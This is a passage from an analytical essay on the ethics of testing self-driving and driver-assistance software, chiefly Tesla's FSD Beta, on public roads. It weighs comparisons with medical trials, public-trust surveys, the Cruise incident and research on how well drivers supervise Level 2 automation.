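Medical researchers also expose some people to risk so that others may benefit. Aarian Marshall wrote in Wired's *The Lose-Lose Ethics of Testing Self-Driving Cars in Public* (2018) that society has found a balance in drug trials between "risking lives today and saving them tomorrow". In a typical trial, an independent board reviews the plan before anyone takes the drug. Volunteers learn about the risks and can withdraw. Many larger trials also have stopping rules and a separate committee that checks the results as they arrive.

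Independent review makes as much sense for cars as for drugs, because a company that has promised a product to paying customers has an interest in finding it safe. Outsiders often can't check the company's judgement, even after a death. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from its crash reports.

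Stopping rules would work on roads too. Suppose people driving by hand have one injury crash per million miles on similar roads, and a beta will cover two million miles. The company could promise to suspend the beta at the fifth injury crash. If the beta is as safe as ordinary driving, it should have about two injury crashes, and the rule has about a 5% chance of suspending it needlessly. If the beta is three times as dangerous, the rule will stop it about 71% of the time.

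A lower limit would stop more of the dangerous betas, but also more of the safe ones. People could argue about the right number, but the company couldn't change it after seeing the crashes. Tesla can stop a release quickly, as it did with version 10.3, but it has not published a limit that would require it to do so.

In *Three Principles for Testing Safety Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, Millar and Heppner (2023) also draw on medical ethics. They argue that companies should alert people who are unknowingly part of a technological experiment, and should keep existing safety technology in place, much as patients in a trial still receive standard care. Signs on test cars would help alert people, though a cyclist who reads one may not be able to do much about it. Keeping existing safety technology is more practical. Before the Tempe crash, according to the NTSB, Uber had switched off the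 Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. Afterwards it kept Volvo's system working alongside its own.

The comparison with medical trials fails on individual consent, because a doctor knows who is in a trial but a test car passes thousands of strangers. However, the US Food and Drug Administration allows some emergency trials on patients who can't consent, if the researchers consult the community, publicly disclose the plan and results, and set up an independent monitoring committee. This seems a better model for road tests than a signed form. Still, patients in these trials must stand to benefit from the treatment, while a cyclist gains nothing from the particular test car that passes.

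Another difference favours Tesla. A healthy volunteer can avoid the risk of a drug trial by staying at home, but if Tesla cancels a beta, its customers will still drive past the cyclist without the software. If they are at least as safe supervising the beta as driving by hand, it adds no risk for the cyclist. So the critics' case depends partly on how safe supervised driving is, which Tesla had not publicly established when it released the beta.

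### The software engineers' code

Software engineers also have a professional code of ethics, shared by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, that puts public health, safety and welfare first. In the student paper on Autopilot, which appeared online in 2019, Vincent applied five clauses of this code to Tesla's conduct before and after Huang's death in Mountain View and concluded that Tesla had violated all five.

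One clause requires adequate testing, which Vincent takes to mean that engineers must thoroughly verify all software before release. Any beta fails that standard by definition. "Adequate" need not mean that much, and Vincent accepts that nobody can test every situation on the road. But the paper also offers a practical alternative, which is for a company to release software only for the conditions it has thoroughly tested.

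The evidence is more troubling for another clause, which makes engineers responsible for detecting and correcting errors. Huang's family said he had repeatedly taken the car to a Tesla dealership because it kept veering towards the barrier it later hit. Tesla said it had no record of such a complaint. Reporters also found an earlier crash into a divider in similar conditions, and a week after Huang's death another owner filmed a Tesla swerving towards the same barrier. If the family is right, a customer found and reported a dangerous fault and the company failed to act, which would undermine the main argument for customer betas.

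Vincent also faults Tesla for publishing information about the crash before federal investigators had vetted it, and for advertising "full self-driving" hardware while some of its engineers reportedly doubted that the system was ready. His remaining charge, that Tesla lacked sympathy after the crash, is weaker because it relies on a clause about speaking up when someone violates the code.

A clause that Vincent does not use applies more directly to public betas. It allows engineers to approve software only if they have a well-founded belief that it is safe. An engineer could hold that belief about a Level 2 beta only with good reason to think that customers will catch its mistakes. However, the code guides individual engineers and gives nobody the power to stop a company's release.

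### Learner drivers and lawful products

Defenders of customer betas point out that people on the road already face many risks they never individually agreed to. Learner drivers practise among strangers, and newly licensed teenagers drive alone past schools. Society decides through its laws which of these risks to allow, and American law allows Level 2 driver assistance. According to Axios, NHTSA described FSD Beta as an expansion of Tesla's existing driver assistance.

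The testing standards support this reply. SAE's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (J3018, 2020) covers prototypes at Levels 3 to 5, and the consortium's recommendations apply only to Levels 4 and 5. If FSD Beta was a Level 2 product, as Tesla told California, neither document applied to its customers.

Tesla's supporters also accused the NTSB of a double standard. CleanTechnica's *Hey, NTSB, Where’s The Evidence Tesla’s FSD Beta Is Dangerous?* (2021) pointed out that the board's 2021 letter cited actual crashes when it criticised Uber and a shuttle operator in Las Vegas, but none involving FSD Beta. The letter did cite fatal crashes involving Autopilot, however, and FSD Beta had covered only about 153,000 miles by March 2021. Even at an average of one serious crash every 150,000 miles, it would have had a better than one-in-three chance of having none by then.

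Tesla now has much more data. Its *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for regulatory exemptions, covers 513 million lane changes that FSD (Supervised) made in North America. The driver-monitoring system had issued a warning in the seven seconds before only 2.5% of them. Tesla also reports 99% fewer minor collisions during highway lane changes with FSD (Supervised) than in its cars driven by hand. These figures are encouraging, but they come from recent software with better monitoring than the first customers had. A driver who gets no warning may also still not be watching.

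Three differences weaken the comparison with learner drivers as a defence of Tesla. Public authorities decide when learners may practise and when they are ready to drive alone, whereas Tesla made both decisions about its own software. An update can also put the same fault into thousands of cars overnight, while a learner's mistakes affect only the car they are driving. Finally, people have to practise on roads to become drivers, but a software company can hire trained testers.

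The critics think the law is part of the problem. In its letter, the NTSB called NHTSA's approach to Level 2 systems "misguided" because the agency waits for problems to occur. The board's view has changed little since. In March 2026 Homendy, in *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, complained that American carmakers still "create and test to their own standards". Widen and Koopman, like Smith, dispute the Level 2 label itself.

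### Who gains and who bears the risk

Nearly all drivers were once learners, so they have imposed that risk on one another. The gains and risks of a customer beta are less evenly spread. Tesla gets data and revenue. It was charging $8,000 for the FSD package when the beta began, and Musk announced an increase to $10,000 within days. Customers get new features early, and most of the testers in Vice's article also posted referral links that could earn them rewards from Tesla. Cyclists on the same streets share the risk but get none of these benefits.

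Tesla's screening gave some applicants a reason to endanger other people. Hard braking lowered an applicant's Safety Score, and Vice reported that within 48 hours people were tweeting about ways to raise their scores, including not braking for cyclists.

When driver assistance fails, the people outside the car can suffer most. In two crashes in 2024, Fords using BlueCruise, a hands-free Level 2 system, hit stationary cars. The NTSB (2026) reported that three drivers of other cars died, while both Ford drivers had minor injuries. BlueCruise was already a regular product, and two crashes don't prove a pattern. People inside the car can die too, as Huang did in a car using Autopilot. But the concern isn't limited to Tesla. In September 2026 NHTSA began investigating openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, over five crashes into stopped vehicles that killed three people and injured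 11, according to Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*.

Lawsuits, recalls and lost sales make companies pay for some of the harm they cause. But Koopman (2023), in *Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, told Congress that companies have significant incentives to cut corners on safety "to the detriment of other road users". Supporters of customer betas reply that cyclists and pedestrians will also benefit if the finished software prevents crashes. They may well be right, but trained drivers could help develop that software at less risk to the public, and the company that expects to profit from it would pay their wages.

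## The view that a beta tests public confidence more than safety

Some people doubt that a public beta is much of a safety test, because Tesla's beta customers volunteered and many already admired the company. They suspect that a company mainly learns from it whether customers will buy the software, enjoy it and put up with its mistakes. The research firm GlobalData treated FSD Beta partly as a test of public confidence in an analysis that Just Auto published in October 2020, as Tesla prepared the first release. GlobalData predicted that a successful rollout would make the public more willing to accept self-driving cars, and that a crash with a pedestrian could permanently damage confidence in every developer's cars.

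### Who volunteers, and what they notice

Tesla did not disclose its criteria for choosing its first outside testers. According to Vice, they all seemed to be investors, presidents of Tesla clubs or people who had publicly declared their loyalty to the brand. Most of those who turned down an interview were afraid of losing access to the beta, and two said they mainly wanted to avoid making Tesla look bad.

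Enthusiasts can be good testers. They know the software's history, and some test each new version at the same difficult junction. But they forgive faults that would make an ordinary driver switch the feature off, so their patience is a poor guide to how the public will react. The wide release in November 2022 reached a more varied group, although all had paid for the feature.

Customers also notice discomfort much more easily than danger. Jerky braking can spoil every trip, but if a car overlooks a pedestrian once every million miles, few owners will ever see it happen. If engineers work mainly from complaints, they will fix the braking first.

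Making a car brake for fewer false alarms makes the ride more comfortable, but it can also delay the car's response to a real hazard. The NTSB found that the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 was set to hold back hard braking for one second after its software detected an emergency, because Uber was worried about false alarms. Passengers would probably have rated the car lower without that delay.

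### Why companies expand

A company can also have financial reasons to expand a beta. When Tesla opened FSD Beta to all its North American buyers in late 2022, it recognized $324 million of revenue that quarter that it had deferred until it delivered the features. The pay package that Tesla's shareholders approved for Musk in November 2025 has product targets that include 10 million active FSD subscriptions and one million robotaxis in commercial service, but no target for crash rates.

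This doesn't prove that Tesla ignored safety when it decided to expand. Every company releases products partly because people want them, and a serious crash would reduce Tesla's sales. But the rewards for expansion are specific and public, and Tesla has not published specific safety targets.

### What each signal measures

A beta gives the company several kinds of information, and most of them say more about acceptance than about safety.

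| Signal | Acceptance | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and subscriptions | Whether people will pay for the feature | Almost nothing |
| Miles or hours of use | Whether customers keep switching it on | Nothing alone, but a crash rate needs this figure |
| Ratings | Comfort, convenience and value for money | Only faults that are frequent and noticeable |
| Interventions | How nervous or impatient drivers are | How often the software makes dangerous mistakes, if someone sorts the takeovers by cause |
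| Crash reports | Very little | The most direct evidence, but rare and sometimes incomplete |

Ratings are the easiest evidence to over-interpret. In a study by the market research company JD Power (2024), robotaxi passengers rated the experience 8.53 out of 10 on average. The score combined five categories: comfort and convenience, starting the ride, riding in the vehicle, availability and cost, and the vehicle's technology. Riders can judge all of these, but none of them measures the risk of a crash.

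Most interventions have little to do with danger, though they look more like safety data. When Schwall and colleagues simulated the takeovers from 6.1 million miles of Waymo's supervised driving in 2019, more than 99.9% ended without contact. The other 29 ended in contact, so the drivers must have switched the system off more than 29,000 times, or at least once every 210 miles on average. Many takeovers were presumably routine, because Waymo counted every return to manual driving.

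Customers may take over less often even as the car becomes more dangerous. Suppose they take over 1,000 times in 100,000 miles, and 5 of those takeovers prevent a crash. An update then makes the car smoother but worse at detecting cyclists. Over the next 100,000 miles, customers take over only 500 times, but 10 of those takeovers prevent a crash. Tesla's count of critical interventions avoids this problem in principle, but someone still has to decide which takeovers were critical.

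Crash reports depend on people being willing to make them. A customer who scrapes a wall with FSD engaged may keep quiet, especially if they love the company or fear losing the software. In 2021 Tesla also made its testers sign an agreement about what they could share.

### The non-disclosure terms

In September 2021 Vice reported that members of Tesla's early-access programme had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to get FSD Beta. The agreement barred testers from talking to journalists or giving them test rides. It also warned that "a lot of people" wanted Tesla to fail, and suggested that testers "consider sharing fewer videos".

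Many testers posted videos anyway, including of bad mistakes, and these were the best public evidence of how the software drove, but the selection was skewed. One tester, Rafael Santoni, said he left 90% or more of his testing time unpublished because publishing it would be too much work. Galileo Russell, whose car swerved towards people on a crossing in Seattle, deleted the video after a clip from it spread on Twitter. He explained that Tesla didn't want testers to share every clip, and he promised to be more selective.

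Soon after Vice's article, an interviewer at a technology conference asked Musk about the agreement. According to Business Insider (2021), Musk replied, "I don't know why there's an NDA, we probably don't need it," and added that people seemed to ignore it. On 11 October Musk joked on Twitter about something that would "be available in perforated rolls". Jalopnik's *Tesla Does Away With The NDA On FSD Beta Footage* cited this as confirmation that the newest version, 10.2, no longer came with the agreement.

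The next day, NHTSA sent Tesla a Special Order, a legal demand for information, as part of an existing investigation of the company's cars. In the accompanying letter, NHTSA (2021) said that it relies on consumers' reports to find possible defects, and it called any agreement that might discourage testers from reporting safety concerns "unacceptable". It also objected to limits on what testers could say in public, because these too make it harder for the agency to learn about safety problems.

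Tesla had to provide copies of its agreements with employees and customers and explain how people accepted them. It also had to say whether owners who used Autopilot had agreed to similar terms. A company officer had to swear to the answers by 1 November. Failure to respond could cost Tesla up to $22,992 a day, to a maximum of about $115 million.

Tesla's formal answer does not appear to be public. Its answer to another Special Order, in July 2023, is not public either, because the company requested confidentiality for the entire response, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Special Order* (2023). Teslarati reported that non-disclosure terms also returned for a time, covering the first wave of version 12.1 in late 2023.

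The order concerned what testers could say, but Tesla's own data matter more. In NHTSA's low-visibility investigation, Tesla asked the agency to keep confidential a submission that included the company's assessment of how well FSD (Supervised) performs. Tesla argued that disclosure would help its competitors, a common and sometimes valid reason. Still, outsiders could watch enthusiastic videos while NHTSA and Tesla discussed the system's performance in private. Tesla publishes crash statistics but chooses what to include.

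### What surveys say about public trust

Recent surveys mostly don't show that betas and robotaxi trials are winning over the public. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) reports an April survey of 2,898 American vehicle owners, carried out with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The company's index of comfort with fully self-driving vehicles was 39 out of 100, the same as in 2024 and two points higher than in 2023, although people had become better informed. In the 2026 survey, 58% could correctly identify full automation, up from 43% in 2024.

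Few Americans have ridden in a driverless car. In a February Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, 5% said they had, and 71% said they would be uncomfortable riding in one (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). In Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, a survey of 1,280 residents also found that 5% had used one recently (MyNewsLA, 2026, *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars*).

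In the motoring organisation AAA's 2025 survey of 888 adults, 13% said they would trust a self-driving car, up from 9% in 2024. Kelley Blue Book noted that this was still below the 15% of 2022. The margin of error was 4.4 points, so the increase may be partly chance. Six in ten drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving car, according to Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*.

Trust also depends on the type of automation. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) draws on surveys of about 2,000 people a year, who first watched a video explaining the levels. Over the period, drivers' trust in Level 2 rose, while trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell. They also became less comfortable with the idea of fully automated taxis and private cars, but more comfortable with automated trains. Among the 316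 drivers who answered both early and late in the period, more than half of those who first preferred Level 4 or 5 later chose a lower level.

The researchers suggest that news about robotaxis passing stopped school buses and driving through police scenes may have contributed to the preference for Level 2. That is plausible, but the survey did not test it. People may also prefer Level 2 because they can still take the wheel, even if they might not do so in time.

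Measures of acceptance can move in opposite directions. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) reports that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened this year while more of them considered using it. People may dislike what they read about a company and still want to use its service. Trust also depends on the task. JD Power found that 54% of respondents had high trust in a self-driving car to pick up food, but only 31% would trust one to carry children.

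Public confidence in self-driving cars varies outside the United States. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. *From Trial to Deployment* (2025), which studied travellers' attitudes to autonomous taxis already in full operation, found that about 66% of respondents trusted the technology to be reliable.

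So a beta may not be a good test of *public* confidence either. Subscriptions and ride ratings come from customers, who are a small and unusually willing part of the public. Both could rise for years while most people remained as wary as before.

### Does a ride build trust?

People who have ridden in a driverless car are far more comfortable with the idea than those who haven't. In the Pew survey, 40% of riders said they would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of everyone else. In JD Power's 2024 study, 76% of robotaxi riders expressed confidence, compared with 34% of non-riders in cities with robotaxis and 20% of the general population.

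These comparisons can't show how much a ride changed anyone's mind, because people who are already confident are more likely to take one. Pew's gap could arise even if no rider changed their mind. Suppose 7 of 100 adults are comfortable with driverless cars from the start. If 2 of those 7 take a ride and 3 of the other 93 do, 2 of the 5 riders (40%) are comfortable, compared with 5 of the 95 non-riders (about 5%).

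Asking riders directly gives better evidence. In July 2023 JD Power surveyed 408 riders and non-riders in Phoenix and San Francisco, where Waymo and Cruise ran driverless taxis. Business Wire reported that 47% of the riders said they had gained trust during a ride, 51% said they had kept the high trust they already had, and 2% said they had lost trust. But these riders were early adopters and were describing the change from memory.

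*TRUCE-AV* (2025) avoids the memory problem by using questionnaires before and after a set of automated drives. The average propensity to trust automation among 28 participants rose from 3.24 to 3.37, a tiny change compared with the differences between participants. Propensity to trust is a general attitude, which is probably harder to shift than trust in one particular car. Together, the studies suggest that rides reassure many of the people who choose to take them, but they don't show how much rides would reassure everyone else.

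### Why trust can rise while the risk stays the same

A rider learns very little about rare crashes from an uneventful trip. Suppose a rider thinks a taxi service is equally likely to have a serious crash once every 10 million miles or once every 100,000 miles. The rider takes 50 trips of 5 miles each, and nothing goes wrong. The chance of 250 uneventful miles is 99.9975% at the lower crash rate and 99.75% at the rate 100 times as high. The rider's confidence in the lower rate should therefore rise from 50% to 50.06%.

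Some increase in trust is reasonable. If a nervous newcomer were right to expect a serious crash every 100 miles on average, the chance of completing those 250 miles without one would be only 8%. The rides should therefore change that person's mind. They can show that a car is not terrible, but they can't distinguish a good service from one that is much too dangerous to expand.

People also read too much into a single impressive manoeuvre. Steve Casner, a NASA researcher who studies how people interact with automated machines, told Vice about a friend whose clip showed a Tesla moving over for a motorcycle, and who began inferring all sorts of other abilities from it. Software that makes room for a motorcycle may still miss a parked fire engine, whereas a human who does so probably understands traffic in general.

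Popularity increases trust too. In *From Trial to Deployment*, more than 76% of respondents said seeing more people use autonomous taxis made them trust the technology more. This is reasonable if other users know something about the risk, but most can judge only from their own uneventful trips. The effect also lets a company raise confidence simply by expanding, then cite that confidence as a reason to expand again.

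None of these changes requires the software to improve. With a Level 2 system, rising trust can even increase risk, because drivers who trust the car may watch the road less carefully.

### Cruise: how confidence collapsed

Public confidence can also fall much faster than the measured risk rises. Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, won permission in August 2023 to charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On the evening of 2 October, a human driver there hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, but hit her and stopped on top of her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

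California's DMV said the video Cruise showed it the next day ended when the car first stopped, and that it had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video. A law firm Cruise hired to investigate concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to play regulators the full video, but a poor internet connection had sometimes interrupted it. Staff who knew about the dragging had not mentioned it.

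On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide two days later, and its chief executive resigned in November. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for omitting the dragging from crash reports. It also accepted a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

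General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the collision was not the only cause. But Cruise had lost a year of driverless service while Waymo was expanding.

Riders could hardly have detected this fault. When Cruise recalled its 950 cars to repair it, the company estimated that the fault would cause a serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By that estimate, Cruise's cars had a 5% to 39% chance of causing at least one such injury in the roughly 5 million driverless miles they had covered by the time of the collision. Three months earlier, almost no riders in JD Power's survey of Waymo and Cruise passengers had said that a ride reduced their trust.

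The cars were no more dangerous on 24 October than on the day before the collision, but people now knew about the fault and had reason to doubt Cruise's account of it. The regulators reasonably treated this as a safety matter, because they depend on companies for much of their information about crashes. When a company leaves out the worst part of one crash, its reassuring figures become harder to believe. Trust in a company's reports therefore matters to safety in a way that trust based on a smooth ride does not.

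### Why confidence is still worth testing

The number of lives a self-driving system saves depends on how much people use it as well as how safe it is. Suppose one system prevents 80% of the deaths that would otherwise occur in the driving it does, but people use it for only 2% of all driving. It prevents 1.6% of road deaths. Another system that prevents only 30% but does 20% of the driving prevents 6%. A company that wants to save lives therefore has good reason to find out what makes people nervous and fix it, even when the cause is harmless.

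The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety likewise notes that most benefits of automated driving require many people to adopt it. It also cites earlier studies in which drivers often switched off their Level 2 features or stopped using them altogether. Schwall and colleagues at Waymo write that reducing injuries and deaths requires both "superior safety performance" and public acceptance.

This is a good argument for testing confidence, but wider use also multiplies the harm if a feature is more dangerous than ordinary driving. If it causes 10% more deaths, raising its share of driving from 2% to 20% increases the extra deaths from 0.2% to 2% of the total. A company needs good evidence that its system reduces harm before it tries to make it more popular.

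How a company seeks confidence matters as well. Waymo published its 2020 data to increase public confidence, but the paper included all 18 real contacts and 29 simulated ones, which a sceptical reader could use against the company. Tesla's non-disclosure agreement discouraged testers from sharing that kind of evidence. Bryan Reimer of MIT, commenting on JD Power's 2026 results, argued that trust requires transparent performance data and clear accountability, and that companies should expand only where the evidence supports confidence.

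A proper test of public confidence would also include people outside the cars, whom subscription figures and ride ratings leave out. Their answers can be very different. In JD Power's 2026 survey, people were more comfortable with self-driving commercial vehicles transporting goods than with any other idea, but only 16% were comfortable sharing the road with a self-driving semi-truck.

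## Whether customers can supervise unfinished driving software

Defenders of customer betas expect drivers to correct the software's mistakes before anyone gets hurt, while critics doubt that untrained people can do so reliably. The evidence mostly supports the critics, but customers seem to supervise bad software fairly well and to become less attentive as it improves.

### Why watching is harder than driving

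The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) cites decades of research in several industries showing that people are poorly suited to monitoring automation. They lose vigilance and become complacent. A car driven by hand soon leaves its lane if the driver stops watching the road, but someone supervising software can look away many times without consequence, and each time makes the next seem safer.

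Better software can therefore make supervised driving more dangerous for a while. Suppose the software makes a dangerous error every 100 miles and drivers fail to correct one in 1,000. They will crash once every 100,000 miles. If engineers then make the errors ten times rarer, but drivers relax and miss one in 50, they will crash once every 50,000 miles, twice as often as before. Once the software makes only one dangerous error every 100,000 miles, the crash rate is no higher than at the start, even if drivers correct nothing.

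FSD may be in that period now. Electrek estimates that version 15 drives about 50,000 miles between critical interventions. At that rate, a customer who drives 12,000 miles a year would have to prevent something serious about once every four years. If customers miss 1 in 100 of these moments, they will miss one about every 5 million miles, but if they miss half, they will miss one about every 100,000 miles. Tesla does not publish the share that customers miss.

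Inattention does not necessarily cause more crashes, because people driving by hand also look at their phones, and software can keep the car in its lane when the driver looks away. The danger comes when the software makes a mistake and the driver has only seconds to respond.

Suppose a car is travelling at 70 mph, or about 31 metres per second, towards a stationary car in its lane, and its software fails to brake. A comfortable stop, slowing by 3 metres per second every second, takes about 163 metres, so good software would start braking 5.2 seconds before the car would otherwise hit the one ahead. An attentive driver might need one second to realise that the car isn't slowing and another to start braking hard. The second figure is roughly in line with *A farewell to brake reaction times* (2016), which found that people driving by hand typically start braking within a second of a situation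 reaching a certain urgency. The car then needs 70 metres to stop if it slows by 7 metres per second every second.

| Driver's eyes when the software should have braked | Hard braking starts after | Distance left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the road | 2 seconds | 101 m | Stops 31 m short |
| Off the road for 1 more second | 3 seconds | 69 m | Hits the car at 7 mph |
| Off the road for 2 more seconds | 4 seconds | 38 m | Hits the car at 47 mph |
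| Off the road for 3 more seconds | 5 seconds | 7 m | Hits the car at 67 mph |

NHTSA's guidelines for in-car screens allow glances of up to two seconds. In this example, a delay that long turns an easy stop into a potentially fatal crash. Most glances don't begin at the worst moment, and a driver who can steer around the obstacle needs less room. But even the attentive driver brakes later than someone driving by hand, because he spends the first second waiting to see whether the car will brake.

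### What interviews, cameras and experiments show

In the largest interview study, published in 2023, Sina Nordhoff and colleagues spoke to 103 FSD Beta users. Users said they had become complacent with Autopilot, Tesla's older and mainly highway-based system. They described letting their minds wander, driving with their hands off the wheel and even sleeping. But they found FSD Beta stressful because it might do something dangerous at any moment, so they felt they had to watch it constantly. This fits the view that people supervise better when the software often fails, but these users were driving with a much worse version of FSD than customers have today.

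Interviews can reveal why drivers stop watching and what they believe about the car. They are a poor measure of how often drivers stop watching, because people don't notice all their own lapses and may not admit to those they do notice. The results also depend on who is interviewed. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a reanalysis of the same interviews, notes that the researchers recruited participants through social media, where enthusiasts are easy to find. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) is based on interviews with 17 active FSD users who had at least six months' experience. These criteria ensured that participants knew the system well, but excluded anyone who had given up FSD after a fright.

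Cameras in the car can record what drivers do without relying on their memory. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, studied drivers this way as they used Volvo's Pilot Assist, which steers and controls speed. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that signs of disengagement more than doubled within a month. By then, drivers were also over 12 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

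IIHS and MIT's AgeLab followed this with two more month-long studies, published in 2024. In the first, 29 volunteers drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist and were distracted for more than 30% of the time they used it, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. In the second, 14 people who had never used such a system drove a Tesla Model 3 more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot and received 3,858 warnings to pay attention, about one every three miles, according to The Star's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* (2024). They usually responded by nudging the steering wheel, and took about three seconds on average, in which time a car at 70 mph travels about 94 metres.

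Quartz noted that Autopilot at the time measured attention by the force on the steering wheel, so a nudge was enough. The drivers may have learned how to stop the warnings without learning to watch the road.

In 2021 Alberto Morando and colleagues at MIT analysed 290 occasions when Tesla owners switched off Autopilot on highways. With Autopilot on, the drivers looked away from the road for longer than when driving by hand, and 22% of their glances down or towards the centre of the dashboard lasted more than two seconds.

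These studies recorded what drivers did in real traffic, but drivers tend to switch automation on when the road is easy, and they might have looked away more on those roads even without it. The studies also included too few drivers to show how often a distracted driver fails to correct a dangerous error.

Simulators allow fairer comparisons because every driver can be given the same road and the same failure. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), a driving-simulator study, participants checked the speedometer less often and looked at a tablet more when the car drove itself than when they drove. But nobody can get hurt in a simulator, and volunteers usually expect something to happen. Many takeover experiments also sound an alarm when the driver has to act, while a Level 2 car often makes mistakes without warning. Experiments also can't easily reproduce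 the effect of using a system for two years without a problem.

Consistent with earlier research, newer studies cited by the NTSB, including one from 2025, found that drivers used phones and other devices more with Level 2 automation than without it. All three methods suggest that drivers pay less attention when using automation, but none has been used to measure how often customers fail to correct the current version of FSD.

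Customers also differ in how well they can supervise the software. Tesla promotes FSD as a safer way for older people to travel, and one of its advertisements features a 93-year-old. The fine print requires the driver to watch the road. Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* that the drivers who need the software most may be the least able to supervise it.

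### Autopilot and the recall of two million cars

The best evidence about drivers who failed to take over comes from NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot, which began in August 2021 after 11 incidents involving Teslas and stationary emergency vehicles. Fortune (2022) reported that in the crashes with video, drivers should have been able to see the emergency vehicles an average of eight seconds before impact.

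NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes by the time it closed its Autopilot investigation in April 2024. It set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) divides the other 467 into three groups. In 211, the car hit something in front of it although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. In 145, the car left a slippery road, and in 111 it left the road after the driver had accidentally switched off Autopilot's steering. NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a role.

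NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that investigators could determine how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, at least ten seconds in 19, and less than two seconds in only 8. In 82% of the 135 incidents where NHTSA could establish how drivers responded, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

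These figures show that most of the drivers had enough time to react and didn't use it. The drivers had also met Tesla's requirements for paying attention, so those requirements were too weak. The figures don't show how often drivers fail, because successful takeovers rarely produce a crash report. Drivers could have corrected 999 errors out of 1,000, and NHTSA would still have the same files.

NHTSA compared Autopilot with other companies' Level 2 systems and called Tesla "an industry outlier" because it combined weak checks on the driver with a system that people could use widely. When drivers tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot also resisted and then switched its steering off, whereas other systems paused and resumed. NHTSA thought this could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving, and that the name "Autopilot" might lead them to trust the system too much.

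On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly every one it had built for the American market with Autopilot's steering feature. Its recall report acknowledged that the controls might not be sufficient to prevent misuse. Tesla changed five things, mostly through an over-the-air update:

- larger and higher attention warnings on the central screen of some models
- stricter checks just after the driver switches Autopilot on
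- stricter checks near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways
- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings
- an optional setting that makes it more obvious when the driver has accidentally cancelled the steering

Nearly 99% of the cars had received the update by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). It's less clear whether the update worked. NHTSA opened an investigation into it on the same day it closed the first one. The agency had already found 20 crashes in updated cars, in all three groups, according to its *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). Its test centre also covered the cabin camera and compared cars with and without the update, but found no difference in when the warnings began. The optional setting was off by default in cars customers already owned, and drivers could change it while driving.

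Koopman told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do as little as possible. The test result supports that view for cars whose camera can't see the driver. The 20 crashes are weaker evidence, because even a repair that prevented most crashes would leave some. NHTSA also had not yet compared the crashes with the miles driven, and asked Tesla for weekly mileage figures. CBT News still listed Autopilot as under investigation in October 2025, and NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result since.

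NHTSA's follow-up excludes FSD, which monitors drivers differently. But the original finding matters for any customer beta, because it concerned ordinary owners using a product that Tesla introduced as a beta.

### Cameras that watch the driver

A sensor in the steering wheel can detect a hand but not whether the driver is looking at the road. Smith told Fortune that a driver can easily keep a hand on the wheel while being "completely disengaged from driving". Tesla and other carmakers have therefore moved towards cameras that track the driver's eyes and head.

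In 2024 Tesla stopped requiring FSD users to press regularly on the wheel, as long as the cabin camera showed them watching the road. This replaced a poor measure of attention with a better one, although drivers' hands may now be further from the wheel. Tesla has since relaxed the requirement to watch the road too. In December 2025 Musk wrote that FSD would let drivers text in some traffic conditions, although almost every American state bans texting while driving.

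Monitoring still has limits. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, September 2026) describes an NBC News investigation that found 43 videos of Tesla owners asleep or otherwise distracted at the wheel. Police in California had issued 13 citations. One owner who sleeps while FSD drives said, "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away." Some owners deliberately defeat the monitoring. The videos can't show how common this is among FSD users, but the owner's explanation is what the research on vigilance would lead us to expect.

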